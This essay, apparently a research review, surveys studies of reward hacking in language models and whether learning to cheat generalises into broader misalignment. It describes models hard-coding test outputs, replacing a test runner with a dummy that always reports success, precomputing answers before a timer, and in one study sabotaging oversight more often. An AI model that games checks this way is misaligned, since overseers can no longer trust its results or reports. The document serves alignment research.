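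Comparison runs used the same training with the cheats disabled. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in these runs, so its higher scores are weaker evidence that learning to cheat caused the misalignment. Training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misalignment scores of the two largest models. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. Some of the misalignment in the reproduction therefore came from the documents rather than from the rewards.

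Golechha and colleagues also found that the reasoning behind a cheat may affect how misaligned a model becomes. They trained one model with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. It still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. It was less misaligned than a copy trained without the penalty, which reasoned openly about cheating. The researchers suggest that the model trained with the penalty may have memorised the cheat.

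### Cheating without harm, and without reward

Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to cheat in harmless ways could lead a model to misbehave more widely. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on short conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games its task. The models then cheated on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic and more serious ones. Some, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

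This training used imitation, with no grader or reward, so the spread of cheating can't show that reward selected for anything. It does show how far a disposition can carry over to new situations once a model has it. All three accounts can explain some spread, but only the self-image account predicts the wider misalignment, which appeared in only some of the models.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes a larger study, with 8,993 tasks whose prompts explain how the reward will be calculated. After fine-tuning on cheats that did minor harm, the model cheated successfully much more often than before on tasks where the harm was serious. The tasks also differ in whether there is oversight, which could help identify a reward-seeker, because it should cheat only where it expects to succeed. But human checkers found that only 64% of the tasks designed to make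 cheating fail worked reliably, compared with 88% of those that allowed it.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity as well as their behaviour. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating gave no misaligned answers on the main test, but a pattern of internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was stronger than in a comparison model. A version of o3-mini that cheated also gave no misaligned answers on the main test, yet it sabotaged oversight more often. These results give some support to the self-image account and show that testing a model only in conversation can miss a change.

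The self-image account also risks becoming empty. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This too produced some misaligned answers on unrelated questions, although the model had broken no rule. The researchers suggest that the model perceived malign intent in the examples. That may be right, but if any odd behaviour can count as a sign of bad character, the account can explain every case of misalignment after the fact. To prevent this, researchers could ask the model, before fine-tuning, what kind of assistant would give the answers in a training set, and use its replies to predict whether that set will cause misalignment.

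### Learning to cheat from honest answers

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post by researchers working with Turner, reports that training can produce reward hacking even when a perfect grader never rewards it. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and it wrote them 28% of the time. They then discarded every solution that contained a special case, checked the rest by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions and the reasoning that preceded them.

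When the fine-tuning prompts still included the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, the model later cheated less. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution it had trained on was honest.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the examples. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. With the instruction removed, the model was learning to think about passing tests without being asked. The same examples raised the rate of cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In all of these models, removing the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. One reader suggested that the models that often cheated already thought about it, so they mainly learned from the examples' honest endings.

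An account based only on final answers can't explain this result, whatever the proposed motive. None of the training examples contained cheating, so they should have weakened a habit of writing special cases and taught a reward-seeker that honesty is rewarded. But the claim about behaviour still holds if we count the model's written reasoning as behaviour, since that reasoning did become more common.

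Turner considers the result a success for the view that training strengthens the thoughts leading to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Another reader pointed out that this view contains two claims. The first is that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely. This is clearly true, and the experiment supports it. The second is that training strengthens the hidden computation that produced the words, which is less certain because the model may learn an easier way to produce them. The researchers did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have helped to isolate the cause. They are almost certain that this mechanism is not why today's leading models cheat.

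### Changing the request and keeping the reward

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect to prevent unwanted behaviour. Developers ask for the behaviour during training, then drop the request when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the expected output. The model learned to cheat, but it cheated less and solved more problems correctly when the training prompts included an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of the four instructions tried, it did better than before training. Irrelevant instructions, such as a request not to use a certain programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

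The method also worked on restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, much as the coin was always on the right. The researchers did not change the reviews, but used instructions to tell the model about the pattern. When they reversed the pattern in the test, the model with the best instruction kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost.

Tan and colleagues, who discovered the method independently, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. They propose that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general tendencies less.

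A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model cheats about 5% of the time when nobody asks it to, a score of −3 in the logistic function. A request to cheat adds to that score. Training continues until the model cheats 95% of the time, which requires a total score of 2.94. Each update raises the general tendency to cheat and the effect of the request by the same amount.

| Request during training | Cheating at the start of training | Rise in the total score | Cheating afterwards, with no request |
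|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5.94 | 95% |
| Mild, adding 3 | 50% | 2.94 | 18% |
| Strong, adding 5 | 88% | 0.94 | 7% |

The calculation implies that the more a request makes the model cheat before training, the better it should protect the model. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of the five cases they examined, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the starting model ignored all the requests. The calculation also implies that longer training should weaken the protection. If training continued until the model cheated 99.9% of the time, the strong request would leave it cheating in 37% of cases afterwards instead of 7%. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues also suggest that longer training weakens the protection, though they suspect this happens because the model forgets what the request means.

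These experiments used imitation, so they held the training answers constant rather than a reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation also reduced wider misalignment in reinforcement learning, where the grader still rewarded the same cheats. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation with two kinds of penalty for cheating, also in reinforcement learning, on the small model Qwen3-4B.

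The reinforcement learning result shows that two models can receive the same reward for the same cheats and end up with different dispositions. Reward alone therefore doesn't determine a model's disposition. To predict it, we also need to know what the model had been asked to do.

Reward still matters, since the models would have been much less likely to learn to cheat if cheating hadn't been rewarded. The behavioral selection model also allows for the effect of instructions. When the instructions ask for cheating, as in the leap-year example, a model that follows them earns the same reward as one that cheats. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that reward alone determines the disposition, but not the claim that reward favours some dispositions over others in a particular set of tasks.

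This result also counts against the idea that any training that rewards cheating will produce a strong reward-seeker. Such a model should keep cheating after the request is removed, if it still expects to gain. The self-image account fits better, since an assistant that cheats on request has no reason to think of itself as a rule-breaker. A narrow habit of cheating when asked would also fit. Such a habit would predict more misbehavior on request, and two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested did become more willing to misbehave on request after inoculation.

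Inoculation may hide a disposition instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The copies still gave misaligned answers when given some harmless instructions. Tan and colleagues had seen a similar result when they told an inoculated model that it wrote insecure code, and they could not explain it. A test that uses only one standard prompt may therefore overstate how well inoculation works.

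### Cheats that did not become villains

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported a result that conflicts with Anthropic's. They used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could cheat on. Unlike the earlier teams, they did not tell the models about the cheats in documents or instructions. They also tried to make sure that no single cheat would work on every task. Both models still found one, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

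The models also cheated more on tasks unlike those in training, such as a chess game against a strong program. On an unfamiliar task about speeding up calculations, gpt-oss-120b worked out the answers before the timer started, which the researchers had not expected. It often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating.

But the researchers detected no other increase in misalignment. The models scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, apart from one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers also found nothing worrying in conversations with the models.

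Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to produce a rule-breaking self-image. Partway through training, they added an instruction that cheating was unsafe, unacceptable and a sign of a misaligned model, while the grader continued to reward it. This instruction is the reverse of inoculation, and a self-image account predicts that it would make the models more misaligned. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered. The models never mentioned the instruction, and their scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

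The results don't fit a strong reward-seeker either. Yudelson and Ivanov would have expected such a model to improve fairly evenly wherever it could game a score. The actual model did well on tasks close to its training but often missed easy opportunities elsewhere. In one maze task, it rarely looked at an available file containing the reward function, though it could exploit the file when it did. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them.

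That seems right about how these models behave, but it may understate their interest in reward. In the experiments with planted beliefs, training to cheat made gpt-oss-120b respond far more to what it thought the grader wanted, even on coding style. The planted documents gave the model this information, whereas in the maze it had to find out for itself. A model could care about reward and still be bad at searching for it, especially since this training slightly penalised long answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell the model where the reward file is. A reward-seeker should exploit it at once, while a model with only a toolkit should do so mainly when the exploit resembles one it has used before.

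### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

Some of these studies put their predictions at more risk of being wrong than others. Two of the game experiments used designs that other researchers had proposed in 2019 and 2020, before anyone had the results. In one, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it where chests were plentiful and tested it where keys were plentiful. The agent gathered more keys than it could use, as expected if it had a drive to collect them. The researchers ran the wall experiment after they had seen the agent in that game ignore the coin, but it was still a fair test because the results could have counted against either "go right" or "go to the wall".

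Turner suggested before the perfect-labels experiment that accurate grading might still lead to bad generalisation, and connects this to the 2022 essay on reward. The forecast was loose, and Turner admits that it did not go as far as predicting that suspicious reasoning would produce suspicious behaviour. A more exact forecast appeared in the discussion of that post. A reader predicted how much the effect would shrink if the researchers removed reasoning that mentioned the tests, and one of the researchers replied with estimates of a 40% reduction for GPT-4o-mini and 70% for the other models. Anyone can check these estimates by running the experiment.

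Yudelson and Ivanov expected varied cheats to generalise more strongly than memorised ones, and thought that forbidding the cheats might cause wider misalignment, but neither happened. They suggested that varied cheats may teach separate tricks instead of one identity. They also suggested that the tasks may have been too similar, since nearly all involved programming, or that the training may have been too weak. Another possible reason they gave was that the synthetic documents in earlier studies may have taught models to associate cheating with malice, although MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment without such documents.

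The first two reasons point to opposite causes, too much variety and too little. Yudelson and Ivanov call the first "somewhat post-hoc" and present all of them as hypotheses. They could test several together by training copies of gpt-oss-120b with either one cheat or many, and with or without the documents. If variety prevents a shared identity, misalignment should appear mainly in the copies that learned one cheat. If the documents cause the misalignment, it should appear mainly in the copies trained on them, regardless of the number of cheats. A reward-seeker should cheat on unfamiliar graded tasks in all four conditions and behave normally where it expects no reward.
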